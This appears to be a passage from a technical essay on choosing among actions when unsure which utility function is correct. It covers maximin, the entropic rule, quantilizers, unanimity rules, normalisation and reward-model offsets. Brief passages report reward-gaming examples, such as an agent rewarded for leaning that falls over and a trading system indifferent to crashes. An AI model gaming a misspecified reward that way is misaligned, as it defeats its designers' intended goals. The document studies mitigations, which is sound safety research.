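*Conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance, uses credences as well as scores. It is the credence-weighted average score over a chosen fraction α of the credence, counted from the lowest-scoring candidate upwards. With α = 0.5, the worst half of the credence for P consists of 0.2 on C and 0.3 on B, so P is worth (0.2 × (−20) + 0.3 × 14) / 0.5 = 0.4.

| Option | Average | Minimum | Largest regret | Mean of the worst half |
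|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | **8.2** | −20 | 22.5 | 0.4 |
| Q | 3.3 | 2 | 12 | 2.6 |
| R | 6.4 | −1 | **7** | **3.8** |
| S | 2.5 | **2.5** | 13.5 | 2.5 |

The rule picks R when α is between about 0.36 and 0.74, P when α is higher, and S when α is lower. It is the same as Bayesian averaging when α = 1, and the same as maximin when α is no larger than the smallest credence.

We get the same values if an opponent may choose the credences but may not multiply any of them by more than 1/α. With α = 0.5, she can double C's credence to 0.4 and give the other 0.6 to B, which makes P worth 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 14 = 0.4 again. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with a particular set of credences. It guarantees that R averages at least 3.8 as long as the right credences are at most double the stated ones. A candidate with a credence of one in a million gets a weight of at most one in 500,000. This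 removes its veto, but also most of the protection if the candidate turns out to be correct.

*Quantile* rules look similar but can behave very differently. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) gives axioms for judging an action by a single point in the distribution of its results. Using the lowest point gives maximin, and using the highest gives maximax, which depends only on the best case. At the 30 per cent point, P scores 14, because the −20 occupies only the lowest 20 per cent, and P wins easily. P would still win if C gave it a score of minus a million. A quantile rule limits how probable a bad result can be but not how bad it can be, so it is a poor choice when one candidate might give an option a catastrophically low score.

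### An opponent who pays

Penalties are more gradual. The best-studied one also involves an opponent who chooses the credences. She may choose any credences q₁, …, qₙ, but she pays β times their *relative entropy* from the stated ones. Relative entropy is the sum of qᵢ·log(qᵢ/pᵢ), which is zero when the two sets agree and grows as they move apart. An option is then worth

V(x) = the smallest value, over all q, of Σ qᵢ·uᵢ(x) + β·Σ qᵢ·log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

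where Σ means the sum over the candidates.

To find her best choice, let Z = Σ pᵢ·exp(−uᵢ(x)/β), and let q*ᵢ = pᵢ·exp(−uᵢ(x)/β)/Z. The q*ᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Rearranging the definition gives uᵢ(x) = −β·log(q*ᵢ/pᵢ) − β·log Z. If we substitute this into the expression above, the terms in pᵢ cancel and leave

−β·log Z + β·Σ qᵢ·log(qᵢ/q*ᵢ).

The last sum is the relative entropy of q from q*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q = q*, so the opponent chooses q* and

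V(x) = −β·log( Σ pᵢ·exp(−uᵢ(x)/β) ).

This is the *entropic rule*. For R at β = 5, the opponent raises C's credence from 0.2 to 0.61, which lowers the average to 2.54. Adding the penalty of 2.03 for this distortion gives R a value of 4.57. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the opponent from changing the credences noticeably, and V(x) approaches the Bayesian average. As β approaches 0, the penalty disappears, so the opponent puts all the credence on the lowest-scoring candidate and V(x) becomes the minimum.

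| β | P | R | Q | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | **7.13** | 6.33 | 3.30 | 2.50 |
| 5 | −11.97 | **4.57** | 3.24 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | −19.20 | −0.20 | **2.69** | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | −19.84 | −0.84 | 2.16 | **2.50** |

As β decreases, the choice changes from P to R at about β = 58, from R to Q at about 2.9, and from Q to S at about 0.33.

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced this kind of opponent into economics in 2001, for people who have a best guess about how the economy works but don't fully trust it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) describes β as the degree of trust in that guess.

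The guarantee weakens gradually as the credences p get further from the right ones. Under any credences q, an option's average is at least V(x) minus β times the relative entropy of q from p. If the right credences for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the bound for R at β = 5 is 2.596, and its actual average is 2.6. A candidate that gives every option the same score doesn't affect the ranking, because it adds the same amount to Z for each. But a candidate with a credence of one in a million can weigh as much as a nearly certain one if it scores an option about 13.8β points lower, which is 69 points when β is 5.

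*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for uncertain reward models, the learned functions that score an AI system's answers in training. If an option's scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus variance/(2β). This shortcut is popular, but it can be badly wrong for other distributions. At β = 1, it gives P a value of about −92, although no candidate scores P below −20.

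A variance penalty can reject an option that every candidate scores at least as high as the alternative. Suppose A scores an option at 30, B and C score it at 2.5, and all three score S at 2.5. The option's weighted mean is 16.25 and its variance is about 189, so at β = 5 the shortcut values it at −2.7, below S. The full entropic rule values it at 5.9, above S.

Hahami and colleagues also derive a version of the formula with the signs reversed, β·log Σ pᵢ·exp(uᵢ(x)/β), from a Bayesian model with no opponent. At β = 5 this values P at 14.2, well above its average of 8.2. The caution therefore comes from assuming an opponent, and that assumption needs a separate justification.

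### How much of this an average can imitate

The logarithm in the entropic rule doesn't affect the order of the options. V(x) is higher exactly when Σ pᵢ·exp(−uᵢ(x)/β) is lower, which is to say when

Σ pᵢ·[−exp(−uᵢ(x)/β)]

is higher. This is a Bayesian average of the transformed utilities −exp(−uᵢ/β). For options whose scores involve no chance, the entropic chooser and an averager with transformed utilities therefore always agree. Strzalecki notes that one cannot tell the two apart by watching such choices alone.

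This result is the strongest support so far for Armstrong's claim that any good reason for taking a minimum can be built into the average. A designer who wants the caution of the entropic rule can transform her candidate utility functions and still average them. Armstrong had in effect already done this for part of his model, where the penalty for disastrous variables, e^(−v), has the same form with β = 1.

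But the two choosers can disagree about ordinary gambles. Suppose a fair coin flip scores 10 for heads and 0 for tails under all three candidates. Its expected score is 5 under each candidate, so the entropic rule values it at 5 and ranks it above S. An averager with transformed utilities and β = 1 values the flip at only about 0.7 and chooses S. Armstrong's route makes her cautious about luck as well as about values. A designer may not want that, since a flip with the same scores under every candidate carries no risk of having the wrong values.

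The agreement also depends on using relative entropy to set the opponent's penalty. Strzalecki proves that with any other measure of distance, no common transformation of the utilities reproduces the rule. For example, with three equally credible candidates and α = 2/3, conditional value at risk gives each option the mean of its two lowest scores. Suppose one option scores (4, 1, c) and another scores (2, 2, c). If c is 10, the first option wins by 2.5 to 2. If c is 0, the second wins by 1 to 0.5. An average of transformed scores can't reverse like this, because the third candidate contributes the same amount to both options. One could still treat the rule's output as a utility function and include it in the average, but this would concede most of what a critic of averaging wants.

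### Smooth ambiguity and other soft minimums

The entropic rule belongs to a broader family. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, describe a person who has one utility function and is unsure which probabilities are right. She works out an act's expected utility under each set of probabilities, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages. With candidate utility functions in place of the sets of probabilities, an option is worth

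V(x) = p₁·φ(u₁(x)) + … + pₙ·φ(uₙ(x))

where uᵢ(x) is the expected score if x is a gamble. A straight-line φ gives the Bayesian average, and a φ that flattens as scores rise gives caution. The entropic rule has φ(u) = −exp(−u/β). In the limit of infinite aversion, as Klibanoff and colleagues point out, the model becomes Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule.

The main attraction of the smooth model is that it separates how uncertain a person is from how much she minds that uncertainty. In Armstrong's example, averaging gives the V1 part a value of 45 whether the failed variable's 10 per cent chance of being necessary is well supported or just a guess. If it is a guess, with 1 and 19 per cent equally credible, the expected value is either 49.5 or 40.5. The smooth model with an exponential φ and β = 5 then gives about 43.2, though it still gives 45 when the 10 per cent is well supported.

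Denti and Pomatto (2022) give axioms for a version of the model and show that a person's choices determine her credences, her utility function and her φ. Their result requires her to believe that enough data would reveal which probabilities are right. If the uncertainty were about values instead, she would have to believe that evidence could settle which candidate utility function is correct. That seems reasonable for a designer unsure what her users want, but less so for a person torn between moral views.

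Another family runs from the sum to the minimum through powers. Here an option is worth

W(x) = (p₁·u₁(x)ʳ + … + pₙ·uₙ(x)ʳ)^(1/r)

where all scores must be positive. At r = 1 this is the Bayesian average, and as r falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. In between, as r approaches 0, it becomes the weighted *Nash product*, which multiplies the scores together after raising each to the power of its credence. The name comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining.

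P and R have negative scores, so we have to raise every score before we can use this family. The Nash product picks R if we add 21 to each score, but P if we add 121. Such additions don't affect the entropic rule's choice, but multiplying every score by ten can change it unless β also rises tenfold. So for any of these rules, a value such as r = 0 or β = 5 sets a degree of caution only for a particular choice of zero point and scale for the scores.

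Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, tested several smooth rules on learning agents. They wanted to avoid fixed thresholds because a designer may not know the right level in advance, and because they thought a priority that fades gradually may fit people's values better than one that stops at a threshold. Their rules transform each objective's score and add up the results. The most successful rule used ln(x + 1) for gains and 1 − exp(−x) for losses, so that losses count heavily but large gains still add to the total.

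The agents worked in four small grid worlds, with one reward for finishing a task and another for avoiding side effects such as broken bottles. By the end of training, the best new rule and an established rule with a threshold did about equally well, so the comparison is mainly about mistakes during learning, where the results were mixed. In the breakable-bottles world, the split rule averaged 5.6 and the threshold rule averaged 2.6. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 100, the split rule still averaged 5.4, but a purely exponential rule fell from 4.6 to −16.3. When they multiplied the side-effect reward by 100, the split rule fell to −4.3, below the threshold rule's −0.2. An agent can therefore be robust to the scale of one objective and still fail when the scale of another changes.

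### Quantilizers

Another way to limit losses is to restrict how far the chooser can depart from a familiar baseline. The best-known proposal of this kind in AI safety is Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*. To illustrate the problem, *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, describes a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

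A quantilizer needs a *reference policy*, a known and trusted way of behaving, such as how human traders choose their trades. It ranks the actions that policy takes by its own utility function, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to how often the reference policy takes it. At q = 1, it imitates the reference policy. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action that the reference policy ever takes.

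Let D(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Since Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q, any cost c(a) that is never negative satisfies

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q)·Σ D(a)·c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. If human traders cause a crash once in a million trades, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 100,000, even if its utility function doesn't account for crashes. The bound has the same form as the one in conditional value at risk, where no credence could rise by more than a factor of 1/α.

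Suppose the reference policy in our table picks S 50 per cent of the time, Q 30 per cent, R 15 per cent and P 5 per cent. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 that ranks options by their Bayesian average picks P 25 per cent of the time and R 75 per cent. This raises the expected average from 3.61 to 6.85, but lowers the expected score under C from 0.7 to −5.75 because P is now five times as likely. A quantilizer can therefore do considerable harm if the reference policy sometimes takes harmful actions that score well.

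Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's main theorems. The true utility is U + I, where the designer wrote down U and left out I. If I is never positive, and its average under the reference policy is at least −k, the quantilizer's expected true utility is at least

E[U] − k/q

where E[U] is its expected score on U. Suppose the reference policy's scores on U are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and k is 0.5. The top fraction q then averages 100 − 50q, so the guarantee is 100 − 50q − 0.5/q. It is highest at q = 0.1, where it equals 90. Pure imitation guarantees only 49.5, and so does a much greedier quantilizer with q = 0.01. If k were 8, the best q would be 0.4 and the guarantee would fall to 60.

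No other strategy has a better guarantee under these assumptions. The quantilizer is in effect a maximin rule over every candidate utility function U + I that meets the two conditions. This set is vast, but nobody has to list its members, because trust in the reference policy rules out the absurd ones.

The quantilizer's guarantee requires that I is never positive. Otherwise, the reference policy could include some actions with enormous hidden harms and others with enormous hidden benefits, which cancel out on average. The quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. Carey shows that it then has no guarantee, while imitation still does. If hidden harms have a known limit, either imitation or plain maximisation offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

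He also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot was meant to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the reward fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximising agents on the true goal in all three tasks. In the hopping task, though, only the greediest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly improved on imitation, and in the other two tasks, driving and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Only the pinball game met the theorem's conditions. The trained agents only approximated the ideal quantilizer, so these results don't refute the guarantee, but they suggest that its benefits can be hard to get in practice.

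A designer also has to choose what counts as an action. If a harm takes ten steps and the system quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.1, the harm could be up to ten billion times as likely as under the reference policy. Quantilizing whole plans limits the factor to ten.

### Leaving the default only by agreement

A stricter baseline rule comes from the economist Truman Bewley. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a person has a set of probability distributions and no way to choose among them. He adds an *inertia assumption*, that she keeps the status quo unless she prefers an alternative. As Bewley (2011), in *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, puts it in brief, she changes only if this raises her expected payoff under every distribution in the set. Applied to values, she leaves a default d for an option x only if

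p₁·u₁(x) + … + pₙ·uₙ(x) > p₁·u₁(d) + … + pₙ·uₙ(d)

for all the credences she allows. If she allows any credences, every candidate must score x above d.

She therefore never does worse than the default on average, whichever credences in her set are used, but she may rarely depart from it. In our table, no option beats another under all three candidates, so an agent who allows any credences keeps whichever option she started with, even P, which scores −20 under C.

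A narrower set of credences makes her more willing to change but can make the result depend on the order of offers. Suppose the default is S, and her credence in C could be anything from 0.2 to 0.3. P and R both beat S throughout this range, but P beats R at 0.2 and loses to it at 0.3. If someone offers her P first, she accepts it and then refuses to exchange it for R, but if R comes first, she ends up with R.

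Unanimity is rare when there are many candidates. If each candidate independently approves of 90 per cent of proposed changes, ten candidates will all approve of about 35 per cent, and fifty will all approve of about half a per cent. Smith and colleagues describe a related problem, "decision paralysis", in which every action is bad by some objective, so the system always does nothing. They suggest that the system should then ask a human, but only if acting scores higher than doing nothing on a plain sum of the objectives.

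In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should have objectives that sometimes leave options unranked. He draws on population ethics, where philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain very plausible principles. Together, the principles imply a cycle in which each population is at least as good as the one before, yet the first is better than the last. Learning the objective from people doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. Eckersley thinks combining ethical theories with a soft minimum doesn't help either, because the designer must still choose an exchange rate between them.

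Leaving some comparisons open removes the contradiction, but Eckersley proves that at least two must be open. If only one were, the others would form a chain that settles it by transitivity. He proves a similar result for a system that assigns probabilities to comparisons. If four principles form a cycle, the system must assign at least one of them a probability of 1/4 or more of being violated.

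Such a system still needs a way to act when it can't rank its options. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking for supervision, choosing at random, searching for a clearly better option and treating the options as equal, and he admits that none of these is ideal. Bewley's answer is to do nothing, which is safe only if the default is safe. When a hospital system has to allocate a scarce drug, not allocating it also affects who lives. Asking for supervision seems better in that case if a person can answer in time.

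### Who sets the limit

None of these theories determines the floor, β, α, q or the default. A floor is a judgement about what is intolerable, so the people who would live with the result can set it better than the designer. It is easiest to defend where there is a natural threshold, such as survival or a legal minimum, and many people favour a floor when they divide incomes. Even then, the people setting it should see how much each extra point of protection lowers the average, since in our table the first 19 points lower it less than the next three.

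β and α depend on how far the credences might be wrong, which is a question for whoever produced them. If a designer's earlier estimates were often out by a factor of two, α = 0.5 is a reasonable start. Strzalecki shows how to measure β from choices between Ellsberg's urns. If a person's utility is the number of dollars, a $100 bet on the urn with known proportions is worth $50 to her. If she values the same bet on the unknown urn at $40, her β is about 122 dollars. Her dislike of unknown urns may be a poor guide to how cautious a machine should be about her values, though, so it seems better to ask her about examples in which the candidates themselves disagree.

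Bewley offers a statistical standard for how large the set of priors should be. In a common regression model, he defines degrees of uncertainty aversion and shows that the estimates from each degree behave like a standard confidence region. An investigator could then choose the set of priors much as she would choose a confidence level, such as 95 per cent. No comparable procedure exists for credences in moral theories, because moral theories make no predictions to test.

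A quantilizer's designer needs a record of the reference policy and an estimate of the harm it already does. She can examine both before the system starts, which is an advantage over a list of credences. But the record covers only familiar conditions, and a policy that was harmless in the past may cause harm when a capable system carries it out on a larger scale.

*Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart*, a team report from a 2023 AI Safety Camp project, argues that a designer can't escape Goodhart's law just by improving her credences. It accepts that nothing beats maximising the average with ideal beliefs, but a system has only an estimate of those beliefs. When it maximises the average under that estimate, it favours options that the estimate overrates. Adding beliefs about the error produces another estimate with the same problem. The project therefore turned to limited optimisers such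 as quantilizers, although it had not yet tested them against plain averaging.

This reply is convincing only for errors whose direction the designer can't predict. If she knows she usually gives candidates like C too little credence, she should raise her credence in C and keep averaging.

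## How the scales of the utility functions change the answer

The comparisons of P, Q, R and S have all assumed that candidates A, B and C share a scale, but the utility functions don't supply one. If we triple every score under C, or add 30 to each, C still ranks every option and every gamble exactly as before. But such changes can alter how averaging and taking the minimum rank the options.

| Option | Average, C tripled | Minimum, C tripled | Average, C plus 30 | Minimum, C plus 30 |
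|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | −60 | **14.2** | **10** |
| Q | 4.1 | **3** | 9.3 | 3 |
| R | **6.0** | −3 | 12.4 | 7 |
| S | 3.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 |

Tripling C changes the option with the highest average from P to R, and the option with the highest minimum from S to Q. Adding 30 to C instead leaves P with the highest average, but it also gives P the highest minimum, which was previously the lowest of all the options.

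Adding 30 to all of C's scores can't change the average's ranking because it adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 to every option. Averaging therefore requires common units, so that a point gained under C means as much as a point gained under A, but it doesn't require a common zero. C's unit and credence affect the average only through their product. Tripling C's scores has the same effect on the ranking as raising its credence from 0.2 to about 0.43, so we can infer little about C's influence from its credence without knowing C's unit.

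Taking the minimum requires common *levels* but not common units. For instance, we must know whether S's 2.5 under A is better or worse than Q's 2 under C. If we replace all twelve original scores with their cube roots, their order stays the same, so maximin still picks S. The averages become 1.44 for P, 1.48 for Q, 1.41 for R and 1.36 for S, so averaging switches to Q.

Comparing levels makes sense when the candidates stand for people, since one person can be worse off than another. It is harder to interpret when the candidates are rival hypotheses about one goal. If C is correct, the chooser gets the extra 30 points whatever she does, so it is odd for them to affect her choice. Minimising the maximum regret avoids this problem because it compares each score with the best available under the same candidate. But comparing regrets across candidates still requires common units. If we triple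 C, R has the smallest maximum regret, but if we multiply C by more than about 3.4, Q's maximum regret is smaller than R's.

### Which comparisons lead to which rule

Economists have worked out which rules each kind of comparison between people's utilities allows. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem covers the case where a rule makes no such comparisons. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) restates it for rules that respect the Pareto principle and rank any two options by their own scores alone. If there are at least three options, such a rule must follow one fixed person whenever she has a preference. For an uncertain agent, this means picking one candidate utility function and ignoring the others except where that function ranks options equally.

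Measuring each utility function more carefully doesn't solve the scaling problem. When we rank two options, each candidate function gives two numbers, and changing its zero and unit can turn them into any other two numbers in the same order, so the size of the gap between them carries no information.

Amartya Sen proposed in 1970 that a rule should be allowed to use comparisons between people, provided one states which comparisons it uses. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call such richer information the most promising escape from Arrow's result. d'Aspremont and Gevers add the condition that swapping people's names doesn't change the result, which for candidate utility functions means giving each equal credence. They prove that if units are comparable and levels are not, the only remaining rule is to maximise the sum of utilities.

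This proof is adapted from John Milnor. Suppose two options have the same total, with scores (1, 5) and (2, 4). Zero points don't matter, so we can subtract 1 from each option's first score and 4 from each option's second score, which leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). The candidates' names don't matter either, so we can reorder the second pair as (0, 1). The two options now have identical scores, so they must be equally good. The same steps work for longer lists of scores. If one option has a higher total, we can subtract the surplus from its scores in equal parts. The reduced option is worse than the original under every candidate and exactly as good as the other option, so the original must be better than the other option.

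If levels are comparable and units are not, the result is *leximin*, a refinement of maximin that breaks ties on the lowest score by comparing the next lowest, and so on. This result requires two further conditions, which the sum also meets: candidates that are indifferent among all the options have no influence, and the rule is not the reverse of leximin, which always favours the highest score.

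The result is so extreme because only the order of the scores counts. If one option scores (2, 8) and another scores (1, 9), the choice between them must stay the same when we replace the 9 with 1,000. The candidate utility function with the lower scores therefore decides every conflict of this kind or none of them, however much the options' scores differ on the other function. d'Aspremont and Gevers describe leximin as making the lowest rank a dictator. In their framework, the disagreement between the sum and leximin comes entirely from which comparisons one can make.

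When we added a candidate that scores every option at −1,000, maximin ranked all the options equally. Leximin fixes this by comparing the next-lowest scores, and it picks S again. But if the new candidate scored S at −1,000 and P at −999.99, leximin would choose P because its lowest score is 0.01 higher.

The Nash product needs only a zero point for each candidate. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, derive this from the result for sums. Taking logarithms of positive scores turns multiplication into addition, so changing one candidate's unit shifts the zero of its logarithm. A rule whose ranking is unaffected by these shifts must rank options by a weighted sum of logarithms, which gives the same ranking as a weighted product of scores.

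But the zero point is hard to choose. In bargaining, it is what each side gets without an agreement, which suggests using a default option. If S is the default in our table, the other three options all score below zero under C, so the product can't rank them. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024), which compares the product with the sum, avoids the problem by setting the baseline at one and using only scores of at least one.

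| Rule | What the candidates must share | What one can change freely |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average | A unit | Each candidate's zero |
| Minimum and leximin | Levels | All scores together, by any change that keeps their order |
| Nash product | A meaningful zero | Each candidate's unit |
| Lowest average over a set of credences | A unit and levels | The zero and unit of all candidates together |

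The last row is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule applied to values. It requires more comparability between the utility functions than either the average or the minimum does, so a designer who adopts it as a compromise between them faces both problems of comparison.

### Three ways to set the scale

If the utility functions have no common scale, one can be constructed from the functions themselves. Range normalisation, which Ted Lockhart proposed for moral theories, makes the gap between the best and worst options the same for every candidate function. Variance normalisation equalises the variance of the scores. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong prefers mean-max, which equalises the gap between the best option and the average one. He reasons that an agent's job is to move the outcome from what a random policy would achieve to the best possible, and he sees no reason for the scale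 to depend on the worst possible outcome.

Range normalisation gives P, Q, R and S scores of 1, 0.11, 0.48 and 0 under A; 1, 0.04, 0.39 and 0 under B; and 0, 0.98, 0.84 and 1 under C. With the original credences, the averages are 0.80, 0.26, 0.53 and 0.20. Taking the minimum also requires a zero point for each utility function. The table below sets this at the worst option for range normalisation and at the mean for the other two methods. The table treats the four options as equally likely.

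| Scale | Average picks | Minimum picks | Credence in C at which R overtakes P on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | P | S | 0.27 |
| Range | P | R | 0.40 |
| Variance | P | R | 0.41 |
| Mean-max | P | R | 0.24 |

Under all three normalisation methods, taking the minimum picks R instead of S, so the original choice was cautious partly because of the scale. Averaging still picks P, but with a credence of 0.3 in C it would pick P under range or variance normalisation and R under mean-max.

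The main objection to range normalisation is that it depends only on the extremes. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Sophie, who has 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. With equal ranges, a lie under the first theory is as bad as condemning ten billion people to agony under the second, so Sophie must not lie, even if her credence in the first theory is only one in a hundred million.

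Variance normalisation does better here. Suppose one theory puts half of its options at 0 and half at 1, while another has 98 options at 0.5, one at 0 and one at 1. Both theories have the same range, but the first has about seven times the standard deviation of the second. Equalising the variances therefore shrinks the first theory's scale by a factor of about seven relative to the second's.

Arrow objected to range normalisation for a different reason. Adding an option that everyone considers the worst can change which option comes first. Suppose we add such an option, W, to our table, scoring −40 under A and B and −21 under C. This widens the ranges of A and B far more than the range of C, which reduces the influence of A and B, and the option with the highest average changes from P to R.

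Mean-max gives a candidate a different weight from its mirror image, which has the same scores turned upside down. If nine options score 10 and one scores 0, the best option is 1 point above the mean. If nine score 0 and one scores 10, the gap is 9 points. The first candidate therefore gets nine times the weight of the second. *Statistical normalization methods* rejects mean-max for this reason. Mean-max also depends on how we list the options. If we list S twice in our table, the mean-max average favours R instead of P.

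*Statistical normalization methods* favours variance, arguing that it does the most to give equally credible theories equal influence. Armstrong objects that the variance depends on irrelevant details. Suppose a candidate's score depends on one decision, worth 0 or 1. Among policies picked at random, its expected score has a variance of 1/4. Now suppose the request for this decision is equally likely to arrive in blue or black ink, and a policy can respond differently to each. The expected score is now the average of two independent choices, with a variance of 1/8. Equalising the variance therefore multiplies the candidate's scores by about 1.41 relative to those of a candidate whose score depends on some other decision. The ink doesn't change the best, worst or mean expected score, so the other two methods don't have this problem.

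The table above set the scales for one particular choice. If the scales are reset for each choice, all three methods give every candidate with a preference the same gap between the options when there are only two, so the average becomes a vote weighted by credence. With three equally credible candidates that rank options X, Y and Z as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, the average would favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. *Statistical normalization methods* therefore sets the scale once, over all the choices the agent might face. This removes the cycle and lets some choices have higher stakes under one candidate than under another, but it requires a probability for every option the agent might ever have, which few people could supply.

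Fixing the scale this way is still not a real comparison of values. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* shows that variance normalisation, like following the most probable theory, can recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation under every credible theory. Armstrong concedes that no normalisation had every property he wanted, and that under any of them, misstating a candidate function's scores could sometimes lead to a choice that is better by its true scores. Range normalisation did best on the formal properties he checked, though he finds it conceptually problematic.

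### Small credences and huge stakes

A candidate with a tiny credence can dominate the average if its stakes are enormous, which is usually called *fanaticism*. If our table gave C a credence of one in a million, multiplying its scores by about 370,000 would be enough to move the choice from P to R.

*Statistical normalization methods* gives an example in which someone is 99.9999 per cent sure of utilitarianism and has her remaining credence in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two theories agree on the value of a life, a lie that saves a billion people has an expected benefit of about 10⁹ lives and an expected cost of 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁰⁰ = 10⁹⁴ lives, so she must let them die.

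Armstrong's example is a made-up "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. For a population of 10,000, that factor is about 10³⁰¹⁰. Even with a credence of one in 10³⁰⁰⁰, this theory would outweigh ordinary total utilitarianism in the average.

When one theory dominates the average, the cause is often the point at which we chose to match the theories' scales. Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of people's welfare, and average utilitarianism by the mean. If we match their utilities for worlds containing one person, the stakes in a world of billions are far higher under total utilitarianism, so it settles nearly every decision. If we match them at 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism settles nearly every decision instead. Neither choice seems better founded, so it is reasonable to use a normalisation that gives both theories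 some influence.

Equalising the scales of the utility functions is less reasonable when the scales are comparable. A theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly, and if a correct theory implies that a great deal is at stake, an agent that shrinks its scores will make worse decisions. Suppose a designer is unsure whether a data leak would annoy her users or ruin them. She can compare the harms directly, for example by what users would pay to avoid each, and equalising the two scales would discard that information.

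The minimum is immune to small credences with large units only in the sense that it ignores credences altogether. It has its own form of fanaticism, in which one utility function determines the ranking because its scores are all lower than the others'. If we subtract 30 from every score under C, C gives the lowest score for all four options, so maximin ranks them as C does. No increase in C's unit has quite this effect, because C's high scores then rise above the others and stop affecting the minimum.

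### Absolute prohibitions

Averaging also works poorly with a theory that forbids an act whatever the consequences. If the forbidden act scores minus infinity, its average is minus infinity for any credence in the theory above zero. If every available act has some chance of breaking the rule, all the averages are minus infinity and averaging can't rank the acts.

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) suggests that a prohibition on torture may instead correspond to a negative score an order of magnitude larger than the one consequentialism gives. A finite score keeps the average usable, but it means the prohibition is no longer absolute. If an act scores −10 under the prohibition and +1 under every other utility function, and refraining scores 0, averaging permits the act when the credence in the prohibition is below one in eleven.

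Under the minimum, a theory can veto an act by scoring it below everything else, even at a credence of one in a million, so the penalty doesn't have to be enormous. If one theory forbids lying and another forbids letting the family die, every option may end up with the same lowest score. Leximin can break the tie, but only by ignoring both prohibitions. It seems better to write any prohibition that should have a veto as an explicit constraint, because someone then has to decide how credible a theory must be to get one.

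Szabo and Modgil propose a more flexible approach, in which a theory's weight depends on the action being evaluated. Their example is a firefighting robot that can save either an unconscious patient or a room full of scarce insulin. Its forecast of how many people the insulin would save is unreliable, so utilitarianism gets less weight in evaluating the choice to save the insulin. They prove that this approach can violate the Pareto principle, for a reason that involves the levels of the utility functions.

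Suppose two theories with equal credences score one action (4, 10) and another (3, 9). The first action is better under both theories. If the weight on the second theory falls to 0.1 for the first action only, that action's value is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6, while the second action's is 6. Subtracting 10 from both of the second theory's scores reverses the result, giving the first action 3.6 and the second 1. So when weights differ between actions, an average requires the theories' utility levels to be comparable, as well as their units.

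### The missing constant in reward models

Designers of AI systems face the problem of levels whenever they take the minimum over reward models trained on people's choices. Such a model gives a number r(x, a) to each answer a to a prompt x. In the standard method, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)])).

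The predicted choices depend only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x doesn't change them. The constant can be different for each prompt. People's choices between answers to the same prompt therefore can't determine c(x), which depends instead on incidental features of training, such as the network's starting weights or a penalty on large outputs.

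Suppose one reward model scores answers a and b at 4 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 2. The first predicts that people prefer a about 95 per cent of the time, and the second about 12 per cent. The average score of a is half a point higher than that of b. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change this difference, but it can change which answer has the higher minimum score.

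| Zero point for each model | Lowest score for a | Lowest score for b |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0 | **1** |
| Mean of the two answers | **−1** | −1.5 |
| Answer a | **0** | −3 |
| Answer b | −2 | **0** |

All four rows describe the same two sets of predicted choices. If we raised the second model's constant far enough, the minimum would always come from the first model, and if we lowered it far enough, the minimum would always come from the second. A penalty on the variance between models has the same defect, because some of the apparent disagreement about an answer may be only a difference in constants.

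A designer can set the constants by subtracting each model's score for a reference answer to the same prompt. The reference then scores 0 under every model, so another answer has a higher minimum only if every model prefers it. This is Bewley's rule of leaving the default only by unanimous agreement, so it is cautious and depends on a good default. Subtracting each model's mean score over a sample of answers is less cautious, but the choice then depends on which answers are sampled.

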